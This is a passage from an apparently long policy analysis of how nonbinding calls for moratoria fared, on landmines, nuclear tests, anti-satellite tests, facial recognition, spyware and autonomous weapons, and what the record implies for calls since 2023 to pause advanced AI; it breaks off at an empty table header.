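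Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. A member that is at war when its notice period runs out must stay in until the war ends.

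Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (November 2026) reported new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines. It also reported at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025 from mines and other explosives left over from wars, the highest total since 2020. That total is weak evidence about the export trade, because it includes those other explosives and some of the mines were laid decades ago. New acquisitions are better evidence, because a country that can't make the mines it buys needs a foreign supplier.

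In June 2026, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk urged states to recommit to ending the production, use and transfer of landmines, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026).

The five withdrawing countries had joined the treaty when a Russian invasion seemed remote. When it no longer did, they thought they needed the weapon and left, even though the ban was binding. The treaty did make leaving slower and more public, since members have to give six months' notice and explain their reasons to the other members. A government that had only declared a moratorium could have dropped it without telling anyone.

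### Nuclear test explosions

The moratorium on nuclear testing began with protests in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out 468 of its 715 tests. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) describes how the protesters got Moscow to close the Semipalatinsk test site and announce a one-year moratorium in October 1991. American campaigners then pressed Congress to match it. President George H. W. Bush objected strongly, but Congress had attached the moratorium to a larger spending bill. He signed the bill in October 1992 and vowed to undo the moratorium the next year. He lost the election a month later, and his successor, Bill Clinton, extended the moratorium and sought a test ban treaty.

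In 1991 the Soviet Union unilaterally suspended nuclear testing and invited other countries to follow. An earlier moratorium, which Mikhail Gorbachev began in August 1985, had failed. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. By 1991 the Cold War was ending and the US Congress was ready to respond.

Other nuclear powers followed unevenly. Britain had little choice but to stop, because it tested in Nevada. The American law halted a joint test there that was nearly ready. France paused in 1992, then carried out a final series in 1995 and 1996. China kept testing until 1996.

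All five then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the General Assembly adopted in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists them as China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

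The halt in nuclear testing rests partly on binding law. Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States told the UN in 2025 that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification of the test-ban treaty. An administration that wanted to test could argue that this statement had ended its duty, although "currently" leaves its intention unclear. India and Pakistan never signed, so their moratoria, declared after their 1998 tests, are purely voluntary.

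North Korea is the main exception to the halt in nuclear testing. It has carried out all six confirmed nuclear tests of this century, the last in 2017, and announced a moratorium in 2018. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network, which has more than 300 stations around the world, detected all six tests.

The network is less reliable for small explosions. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) quotes the treaty organisation as saying it can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Hiroshima bomb was roughly thirty times as powerful. The treaty also allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but only after it enters into force.

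This gap is behind the current dispute over China. In February 2026 American officials accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by using a large underground chamber to muffle the shock waves. They cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded at a station in Kazakhstan. The treaty organisation confirmed that its network had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but could not determine their cause. Rusten writes that the events were more than 100 km from the northern edge of the old test site. China called the accusation "outright lies". Inspectors might have settled the matter in 2020, but it would be much harder now, even if the treaty allowed them in.

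The military value of the alleged explosions depends on their size. The Arms Control Association points out that tiny nuclear tests, with yields below those of ordinary bombs, would give an experienced nuclear power little of military value. But the American officials said China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. A 2002 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which the association reproduces, concluded that an experienced country could use tests of that size to partly develop the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon, and might sometimes be able to conceal them. If the accusation is true, China may have gained militarily from breaking its moratorium.

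#### What the nuclear powers gave up

The United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests before it stopped, more than half of the world's total, and it has the most data on how the weapons behave. Chatham House's *Russia and the US put nuclear testing back on the table* (2025) concludes that a return to testing would not benefit the United States and would help Russia and China more. American laboratories maintain the existing weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. American officials have certified every year since 1996 that they do not need to test.

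The halt in nuclear testing seems a small sacrifice for the United States now, but it didn't seem so at the time. President George H. W. Bush wanted to continue testing, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because senators doubted that new methods of maintaining warheads without testing would work. The 1992 law also allowed testing to resume after September 1996 if another country tested. India tested in 1998, but the United States did not resume.

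India and Pakistan are better evidence that the norm has some force. By the association's count, India has carried out three tests and Pakistan two, so each has far more to learn from another test than the United States does. Neither has tested since 1998, though neither is bound by the treaty. The norm is not the only possible reason, since each also has to worry about the other and about sanctions. But the halt by the larger powers increases those risks, because a country that tests now stands out.

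China, which has conducted 45 nuclear tests, also has more to gain from resuming them than the United States or Russia. A 2012 National Academy of Sciences study found that even experienced nuclear powers would probably need several large tests to deploy new types of strategic weapons outside the range of their past tests, and that other countries would probably detect them. China has been expanding its arsenal quickly without any test of that size, so either the moratorium has limited the designs China can use or China is content with the ones it has.

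#### American and Russian statements since 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not include nuclear explosions (Associated Press, 2025). A February 2026 memo told staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, to carry out the president's directive. The Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (2026) reported that the administration had not explained how they should do so.

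The agency's budget is better evidence of what it was preparing. Exchange Monitor (2026) found no separate line for nuclear weapons testing in the agency's fiscal 2027 request. A demonstration blast would take at least 18 months to prepare, and a full test with instruments could take three years and cost several hundred million dollars. Either would be hard to prepare without funding, although some of the work could be part of other programmes.

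Russia says it will keep its moratorium on nuclear testing as long as the United States does. After Trump's announcement, President Putin ordered officials to draft proposals for resuming tests. In February 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva warned that an American test would set off a "domino effect", according to AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026). In September the foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium and said Russia was still observing its own, according to the state broadcaster RT's *Захарова* (2026).

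Each government has thus tied its restraint to the other's. This discourages either from testing first, but a false accusation could give one of them an excuse to test. Even work on detection can cause suspicion. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve American methods of detecting small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026), and Russia had questioned similar experiments there in 2023 and 2024.

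As of October 2026, no state was openly violating the test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The testing halt among the five original nuclear powers has reached the top step of the outcome scale, "still followed years later", unless the accusations against Russia and China are correct.

### Missile tests against satellites

A direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon is a missile that flies from Earth straight to a satellite and destroys it. Four countries have tested such missiles against satellites: the United States, the Soviet Union and later Russia, China, and India. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022), 16 destructive anti-satellite tests between 1968 and April 2022 produced more than 6,300 pieces of debris.

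Russia prompted much of the concern in November 2021, when it blew up one of its own satellites in a test. US Space Command counted more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris that day, and seven people on the International Space Station, including Russians, sheltered in their capsules.

On 18 April 2022 the United States unilaterally committed not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests and, as with its landmine law, encouraged other countries to do the same. Canada joined in May, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022).

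In December, eight months after the American pledge, the General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

The Secure World Foundation's *Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments* counted 37 countries that had pledged by October 2023 not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, including every member of the European Union. Three years later, the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* still gave the number as about three dozen, so the pledge seems to have stopped spreading. Many more states voted for the UN resolution against such tests than have made the pledge. Of the countries that made the pledge, only the United States had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, so the others were promising not to start.

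Breaches would be easy to detect. Radars in many countries can track the debris, and the missile's launch site shows who fired it. The US State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". The rule is also easy to define because it covers an observable act, destroying a satellite with a missile. Many other proposed rules for space are harder to write because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it.

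#### A cheap promise

The United States gave up little by making its pledge. It had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, when it shot down one of its own that had malfunctioned, and SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) described the pledge as formalizing a policy that had been implicit since then. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the United States had not stated any intention since the Cold War to field a dedicated weapon for destroying satellites. The country also depends heavily on satellites, so debris harms it more than it harms most others.

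The United States kept most of its options too. The pledge allows it to fire a missile at an empty point in space, which tests much of the same equipment without creating debris. Russia had tested its Nudol system that way before 2021. Missile defence interceptors also use nearly the same technology as anti-satellite missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that a satellite can be easier to hit than a missile because it follows a predictable path. A country with good interceptors can therefore threaten satellites without testing against one.

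Because of this overlap, governments may see any limit on anti-satellite weapons as a limit on missile defence. The federation argues that states could still ban the tests that create debris, because those tests have little military value. The argument is reasonable on military grounds, but it also means that a ban would leave most of the threat to satellites in place. Russia and China on one side and the United States on the other each favour rules that would restrict the other side more. Russia and China want a treaty that prohibits weapons placed in orbit, and see Golden Dome, the American plan for orbital missile interceptors, as the main danger. Washington considers bans on particular technologies unworkable and prefers voluntary rules of behaviour.

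There has been no publicly known destructive anti-satellite test since Russia's in 2021. The pledge may have helped by making another test more embarrassing, but five years without one is weak evidence of that, because the 16 tests in 54 years average about one every three years, and there were longer gaps before anyone made a pledge. The countries most likely to test next have not made one.

Meanwhile the competition has moved to weapons the 2022 pledge does not cover. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it was operating weapons in orbit, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). Two months earlier, the US delegate had given a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, none of which mentioned the pledge.

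The pledge is not American law, so any president could withdraw it. Two members of Congress introduced resolutions in December 2022 to support the UN vote, but these lapsed. The Lowy Institute found no later bill to make the pledge binding. Congress did pass a binding ban in 1985, when it barred the Reagan administration from testing weapons against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. The next year Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

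## Why did some calls change behaviour and others not?

The halts on nuclear tests, mine exports and anti-satellite missiles lasted longer than almost anything that followed the UN calls on spyware, facial recognition and autonomous weapons. The table grades each case by the highest step anyone reached on the outcome scale: 1 (discussed), 2 (endorsed in words), 3 (a rule or policy), 4 (followed in conduct) or 5 (still followed years later). The last column is a separate judgement, because a high grade can have causes other than the request.

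| Case | Step | Reason for the grade | What the request contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics to Clearview, police facial recognition | None | It never paused sales | Nothing visible |
| Commons committee to the UK government, police facial recognition, 2019 | 1 | Police went from trials to regular use | Perhaps kept the idea of a law alive |
| European Parliament to EU governments, spyware, 2023 | 1 | The Commission offered only guidelines | A debate |
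| Heyns to all states, autonomous weapons, 2013 | 2 | Cuba and Sierra Leone backed moratoria | Started the talks |
| Kaye and others to all states, spyware, 2019–2021 | 2 | Costa Rica backed a moratorium | Wording for later declarations |
| Kaye to all states, facial recognition, 2019 | 3 | Morocco's regulator announced a moratorium | Possible, unproven |
| OHCHR to all states, facial recognition, 2020–2021 | 3 | Italy suspended public cameras but exempted police | Probably little |
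| EU data protection bodies to EU lawmakers, facial recognition, 2021 | 3 | The AI Act bans live police use, with exceptions | Probably narrower exceptions |
| San Francisco's ban, 2019 | 3 | Police asked other agencies to run searches | Local campaigns mattered; UN calls did not |
| New Orleans' ban, 2020 | 3 | The council reversed it after about 19 months | Unknown |
| Virginia's moratorium, 2021 | 3 | A law ended it after a year, as planned | Unknown |
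| California's body-camera moratorium, 2020 | 3 | It expired on its end date | Unknown |
| Campaigners to robot makers, autonomous weapons, from 2014 | 3 | Clearpath and others made written promises | Strong for Clearpath |
| Google's staff to Google, military AI, 2018 | 4 | Google left Project Maven, but dropped its weapons rule in 2025 | Most of the pressure |
| Critics to IBM, facial recognition, 2020 | 4 | It left the general market; a UK contract raised doubts | Chose the issue, not the moment |
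| ACLU's coalition to Amazon, facial recognition, 2018–2020 | 5, in part | The pause survives with a narrower scope | Chose the issue, not the moment |
| Critics to Microsoft, facial recognition, 2020 | 5 | The ban stands, with no known breach | Some, after IBM and Amazon moved |
| United States and General Assembly to all states, mine exports, 1992–1993 | 5 | Dozens of states stopped, and most later joined a treaty | Some |
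| Soviet Union and United States, nuclear tests, 1991–1992 | 5 | No confirmed test since 2017 | Each halt encouraged others |
| United States and General Assembly to all states, anti-satellite tests, 2022 | 5 | No known destructive test since 2021 | Little, since most who pledged had never tested |

A high grade doesn't mean a large effect. Microsoft reached step 5 with a ban, but lost no existing police customers in the United States. Virginia reached only step 3, but its halt ended with a law that put new limits on police.

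The outcome depended heavily on who was asking whom. The UN experts wrote to every state at once, and no state's halt can be confidently traced to them. Requests that led to step 4 or 5 mostly came from people with some leverage over a named company, such as its staff, or from governments that had already stopped the activity.

### What gets a halt started

Scandals often help explain when a halt happens, but they don't always produce one. The protests over George Floyd's death explain why IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all acted on facial recognition in the same week of June 2020. The Pegasus Project was at least as great a scandal for the spyware trade, but no government is known to have halted the trade because of it. The United States instead blacklisted NSO and Candiru, two firms whose customers investigators had caught misusing spyware. Governments find it easier to punish the firms implicated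 in a scandal than to stop competitors who can say they did nothing wrong. Bad news can also end a halt, as it did for facial recognition in New Orleans when homicides rose.

A call is more likely to change behaviour when one person or body can take the decision. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition with a two-paragraph blog post, whereas any one of the 128 states in the CCW can block a decision on autonomous weapons. But every government that heard Heyns in 2013 could have declared a moratorium alone, and none did. The power to act alone isn't essential either, since Congress halted American nuclear testing against the president's wishes. An actor that can stop alone can usually also reverse that decision alone, as Google did when it dropped its rule on weapons.

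Many of the successful halts required governments to give up little. When the United States promised not to destroy another satellite with a missile, it had not done so for 14 years. But most governments would also have given up nothing that year by stopping work on autonomous weapons in 2013, and even France, which did not intend to acquire any, declared no moratorium.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, suggest that states may be reluctant to give up a capability before they know its military value. In 2013, a moratorium on autonomous weapons would have closed off an option of unknown value, even though states seemed to be giving up nothing by agreeing to it. Wareham (2018), who coordinated the campaign against these weapons, listed the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Britain as still spending on them. How much a state gives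 up also doesn't explain why India and Pakistan have refrained from nuclear testing, since they have more to learn from a test than the United States does.

Whether the decision-maker depended on the technology explains the outcomes better than whether it was a buyer or a seller. The spyware calls went to governments, which buy most of the spyware, while the facial recognition pledges came from sellers. But Clearview was a seller too, and it carried on because police were its main market. San Francisco's supervisors, who could do their job without facial recognition, barred their own city's police from using it. An interior ministry that relies on spyware for its investigations is in much the same position as Clearview.

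### What makes a halt last

It is easier for rivals to hold each other to a promise when they can see it being broken. Large nuclear tests and the destruction of satellites are hard to hide. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that, for each of three types of nuclear treaty, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, though weaker earlier systems had significant ones.

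The police in London publish a log of their facial recognition deployments, but this visibility did not stop them because they had never agreed to stop. Visibility isn't always necessary either, since Microsoft's ban has stayed in place for six years even though outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. Microsoft did not make its ban conditional on its rivals doing the same.

Hostile governments often keep to a moratorium only if the other side does the same. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states comply with arms control mainly because they fear that others will respond in kind, and much less because they fear legal consequences. The Soviet Union's two moratoria on nuclear testing support this argument. In both 1985 and 1991, Moscow could stop on its own authority, few states had the bomb, and other governments could detect large tests, but only the second halt lasted, because the US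 Congress matched it. The end of the Cold War made that response much easier, so the comparison isn't clean, but it does show that detectable tests and a small number of nuclear states were not enough to make a halt last.

A halt should be easier to organise when there are few suppliers, but each refusal then matters more. After IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew, police could still turn to Clearview for facial recognition, and the Atlantic Council's first count of spyware vendors reached 49. Only a few states could have built autonomous weapons in 2013, but they were the ones least willing to stop.

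Having few suppliers helps most when one authority controls them all. Scharre and Lamberth describe how Japan's Tokugawa government ordered gunsmiths to move to a single city in 1607, authorised almost no orders except its own, and paid the gunsmiths whether they made guns or not. Guns then had no significant role in Japanese warfare for about 250 years, although the government never formally banned them. No government today controls the spyware trade to that degree, but Israel licenses the exports of several leading vendors and could restrict much of the trade.

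Exit conditions mostly affect how a halt ends. Virginia's moratorium lasted until the legislature had written rules, while California's expired. Microsoft's ban remains in place because its condition has not been met, but Amazon's pause has lasted just as long with no stated condition since 2021. Few followed OHCHR's call in 2020, even though its conditions were precise.

### Arms control theory and the weapons cases

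Scharre and Lamberth's theory fits the weapons cases best. They studied attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity onwards and argue that arms control has the best chance when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes the danger of destabilising a crisis or upsetting the social order. Feasibility depends on whether the line between what is allowed and what is banned is clear, whether states can comply in practice, whether others can verify that they do, and how many states have to take part.

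Their theory explains why moral authority alone achieves so little against a useful weapon. Pope Urban II banned crossbows against Christians in 1097, and a church council repeated the ban in 1139, but crossbows were widely used by the end of the twelfth century. Spyware is similar in that it works, many governments can buy it, and any government that gives it up has to assume that others will not.

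Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing" on whether it succeeds. The evidence mostly supports this for agreements among states. The nuclear testing halt has held for decades without a treaty in force, while five countries near Russia left the binding Mine Ban Treaty once they felt threatened. Within a country, however, legal status does matter. The Trump administration could restart a spyware contract that Biden's order had held up, but it can't cancel the injunction that stops NSO from attacking WhatsApp.

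A weakness of the theory is that the main evidence of how much states value a weapon is whether they give it up. Chemical weapons slow an enemy by forcing soldiers to fight in gas masks, yet most armies have renounced them. One can say afterwards that their horror outweighed their usefulness, but it would have been hard to predict this with confidence. The theory is more informative about feasibility, because one can usually count the states involved and test how clear a rule is before anyone decides.

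Scharre and Lamberth expect a complete prohibition to hold better than one that permits some uses, because it is clearer. States broke the early twentieth-century limits on bombing and submarine warfare, which had allowed both for some purposes. The EU's ban on live facial recognition has exceptions for the police, so the theory would predict pressure to widen them. Scharre and Lamberth add that complicated rules last better in peacetime than in war, so a police regulation may hold better than a rule of war.

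### How norms spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) is more optimistic about persuasion. It defines a norm as a shared standard of how a certain kind of actor ought to behave. Campaigners, whom it calls norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few governments. If enough governments adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point, and others follow because they want approval or fear looking like outsiders. Eventually people may take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

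Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink found that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and 48 more did so in the next twenty years. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban on landmines, and about twice as many signed the treaty that December.

Several of the cases fit this pattern. About three dozen states have promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, well short of the roughly 64 that would make a third, and the number has hardly changed since 2023. Only Costa Rica is known to have called for a spyware moratorium at the UN. Finnemore and Sikkink also say that before the tipping point, little changes without strong domestic campaigns. That matches the protests in Kazakhstan that closed the Soviet test site, and the pressure on American cities and companies over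 facial recognition. The UN rapporteurs had good arguments and a platform, but few organised supporters in the countries that mattered.

The theory explains autonomous weapons less well. By the campaign's count, 130 states, about two-thirds of the world's total, favour a binding treaty, yet no cascade has produced one. Finnemore and Sikkink's explanation would be that a cascade also requires "critical states", those without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. Russia and the United States plainly qualify. But after a norm fails, one can nearly always find a critical state that refused it, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars have no theory of when a tipping point will come. Supporting a treaty also isn't the same as adopting the norm, which nearly all of those 130 states could do now by halting their own programmes.

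A norm's strength is distinct from its effect on behaviour, and the excuses people make can be evidence that a norm exists. In the 1990s the United States explained why it had to keep landmines in Korea, which it would have had no reason to do if nobody had thought landmines wrong. By this test there is some norm against selling facial recognition to police, because Amazon insists that it hasn't relaxed its pause. The Metropolitan Police also justifies its cameras, but with arrest figures and accuracy tests, so it seems to accept a norm against careless use but not one against any use.

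### Soft law and who interprets it

In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treated legal force as a matter of degree. A rule becomes harder as it becomes more precise, more binding and gives a third party more power to decide disputes, as Shaffer and Pollack summarise the idea in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010). Abbott and Snidal thought states often had good reasons to choose softer arrangements. These are easier to agree on, leave governments more freedom, allow for adjustment when the future is uncertain, and help parties with different interests to compromise.

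Abbott and Snidal's account of soft law explains well why 27 states could sign the Pall Mall code on spyware, but it fits the moratorium calls poorly because nobody had agreed to them. The benefits they describe come from states making a bargain with each other, and Kaye's request was soft law only in the loosest sense. The mine export moratoria are a better example, since they probably made the later treaty easier to join.

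Of Abbott and Snidal's measures, the power of a third party best predicts which restrictions held. The executive branch judges its own compliance with Biden's spyware order, and Amazon decides what counts as a police department. By contrast, Italy's data protection authority refused to approve the interior ministry's live facial recognition system, and a court decides whether NSO may go back to attacking WhatsApp. Precision alone mattered much less. For example, the Pentagon has a detailed review of autonomous weapons but runs it itself.

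Shaffer and Pollack think the scholarship on soft law is too hopeful. They argue that states that dislike an existing rule often promote a softer one to undermine it, particularly when powerful states disagree. They also expect these disagreements to turn open discussion into hard bargaining. The talks on autonomous weapons fit this pattern, beginning as an exchange of expert views and ending with delegates bargaining over single words in the early hours of a Saturday.

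### Whether campaigners copied the wrong model

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in 2021 that the campaign against autonomous weapons had borrowed too much from the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. A landmine is a recognisable object with recognisable victims, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon, and an autonomous drone may look the same as a piloted one. Autonomy also leaves no characteristic injury for campaigners to photograph. The argument that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers might weaken as the software improves.

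They advised campaigners to argue instead that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, which better software would not change. They said the treaty should require human control, because a forbidden category of weapon would be hard to define. They also wanted the CCW to decide by majority, which its founding treaty does not rule out.

Events have supported much of Rosert and Sauer's argument. The definition that the CCW's experts agreed in September 2026 was in dispute within weeks, while a requirement of human judgement and control survived in the text. In November, the consensus rule kept supporters from getting their treaty mandate. But Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign had too few backers, with 30 states calling for a ban in 2020, and support has grown enormously since then without a change of model. Their diagnosis also emphasises strategy, but Russia objected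 more to any new prohibition than to the campaign's framing, and an appeal to dignity probably would not have persuaded it.

The landmine campaign could also succeed without the great powers, which the campaign against autonomous weapons perhaps can't do. A mine ban protects farmers in any country whose army gives up mines, but a treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would leave out the armies most likely to use them. Campaigners seem inclined to adjust the old model but keep its core. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, recommends strategies on messages, partners and tactics that preserve the movement's fundamental principles.

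### Indirect effects and cover for delay

A call can have an effect without producing a halt. Heyns's call put autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda, and the campaigners' 2022 declaration in Geneva used wording from Kaye's. The Pall Mall code also overlaps with the reforms Kaye proposed, but experts would probably have arrived at many of the same safeguards without him.

Campaigners sometimes ask for a halt in the hope of getting stricter rules as a compromise. It is hard to prove that this works, because that requires knowing what the rules would otherwise have been. The EU's AI Act offers the closest comparison, because the Commission published its draft before the data protection bodies asked for a full ban. The final Act allows live facial recognition for fewer offences than the draft did. The Parliament's negotiators had also pushed for a full ban, so the data protection bodies'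 call explains at most part of the change.

Calls may instead help governments delay, since a government can welcome the discussion, join a process and keep doing what it was doing. Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar Jan Klabbers, who warned that soft law can provide a smokescreen for officials exercising power at citizens' expense. Two cases fit this worry. The European Commission replied to the spyware inquiry by promising guidelines and declining to propose a law, and in September 2026 Russia wanted to keep the talks on autonomous weapons as a forum for discussion.

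In both cases, however, the cover came from what governments offered in place of a halt. Nobody could claim to be following Heyns's call while developing the weapons. Governments had dropped the part of his plan that would have made delay harder for them. Company pledges are more open to the charge of providing cover, because a firm can announce a broad pause and write a narrow one into its contracts, as Amazon did. But Amazon extended its pause a year later, when it was under much less pressure, rather than waiting out the protests and resuming.

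Asking for a halt may sometimes prevent campaigners from winning a rule they could have had, but no case here clearly shows this. The governments that rejected a spyware moratorium later discussed safeguards with some of the groups that had demanded one, and Britain is now drafting a facial recognition law after ignoring a parliamentary committee's request for a halt.

### Limits of the inference

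Twenty rows are very few for testing seven explanations, and the rows are not independent. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft acted in the same week for overlapping reasons, so they are closer to one case than to three. Several UN calls repeat each other. The proposed causes also tend to occur together. Nuclear testing had few participants, breaches were visible, and the United States had little to lose by stopping, but the table doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

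The weapons moratoria are in the table because they lasted, so we should expect them to have the highest grades. A fairer sample would include more failures like the Soviet moratorium of 1985. The other cases are there because journalists, campaigners or officials wrote about them, which could bias the results either way. The table would omit a police force that quietly stopped using facial recognition after reading a UN report, and it would also omit the many appeals that nobody answered or remembered.

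Calls and policies also often respond to the same event. The Pegasus Project prompted both the joint letter of July 2021 and, at least in part, the American blacklisting that November. One could therefore give the letter too much credit for the blacklisting, or too little. Officials who had read years of reports by the same campaigners may have been readier to act when the story broke.

Some of the grades are uncertain. If Amazon has been letting police compare faces under another label, its row should drop to step 3, and the case for pressure on named companies would lose one of its main examples. If the American accusations against China are right, the nuclear moratorium has been weaker than it looks. Israel's export licences and Amazon's list of police customers would settle some of these doubts, but neither is public.

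## What does the record imply for nonbinding pauses on advanced AI?

Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and eventually the heads of AI companies have called for pauses or slowdowns in advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems developers expect to surpass them. These calls, like those by Heyns and Kaye, were not binding, but many of the people behind the later ones work for the companies that would have to stop.

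### The calls and what followed them

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 and 2018 appeals on autonomous weapons, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter called for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify it, and that it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the limit as models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different rule because a smaller model can be more powerful. Outsiders would have struggled to apply either rule, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it.

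No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so this was probably OpenAI's plan anyway. In May, Google said it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company in July. A dozen members of the European Parliament wrote that they agreed with the letter's core message and wanted a summit of world leaders. Britain held an AI summit that November, but its declaration did not mention a pause.

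The clearest halt that spring came from a regulator. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks, until it had improved its privacy information and age checks. The Garante had legal power over the company and told it what to fix.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Under the statement, the prohibition should not be lifted before there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A signatory writing in Asia Times contrasted this global ban with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Strictly, the ban was also a moratorium,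 because the statement set conditions for lifting it.

The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories to the superintelligence statement, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right. thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports the institute's own poll, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The companies kept building, and no government is known to have adopted the prohibition. The statement did not say who should impose the prohibition, so no particular government or company had to respond.

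The calls of 2026 came from inside the industry and were more modest. In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, argued that the world needs a way to slow or temporarily halt AI development. Quartz (2026) quotes Clark comparing the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Semafor reported that Claude already wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, and the company thought models might soon design their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

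On 28 July, employees of several laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories on the first day, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. An estimate in the same post, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, is that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's signed. The total later reached 1,376, at least a quarter of them anonymous, according to Deseret News (2026).

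Both companies endorsed the statement. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) made it sound like a demand to slow down immediately, but the signatories had asked only for the means to slow down later.

The strongest of the industry's calls came in September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about human extinction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

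1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Musk endorsed his call within hours, and that Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), President Trump told reporters the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces".

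Two weeks later, the president signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies, which promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The promises are not legally binding, although *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

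| Call | What it asked for | Exit condition | Highest step, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
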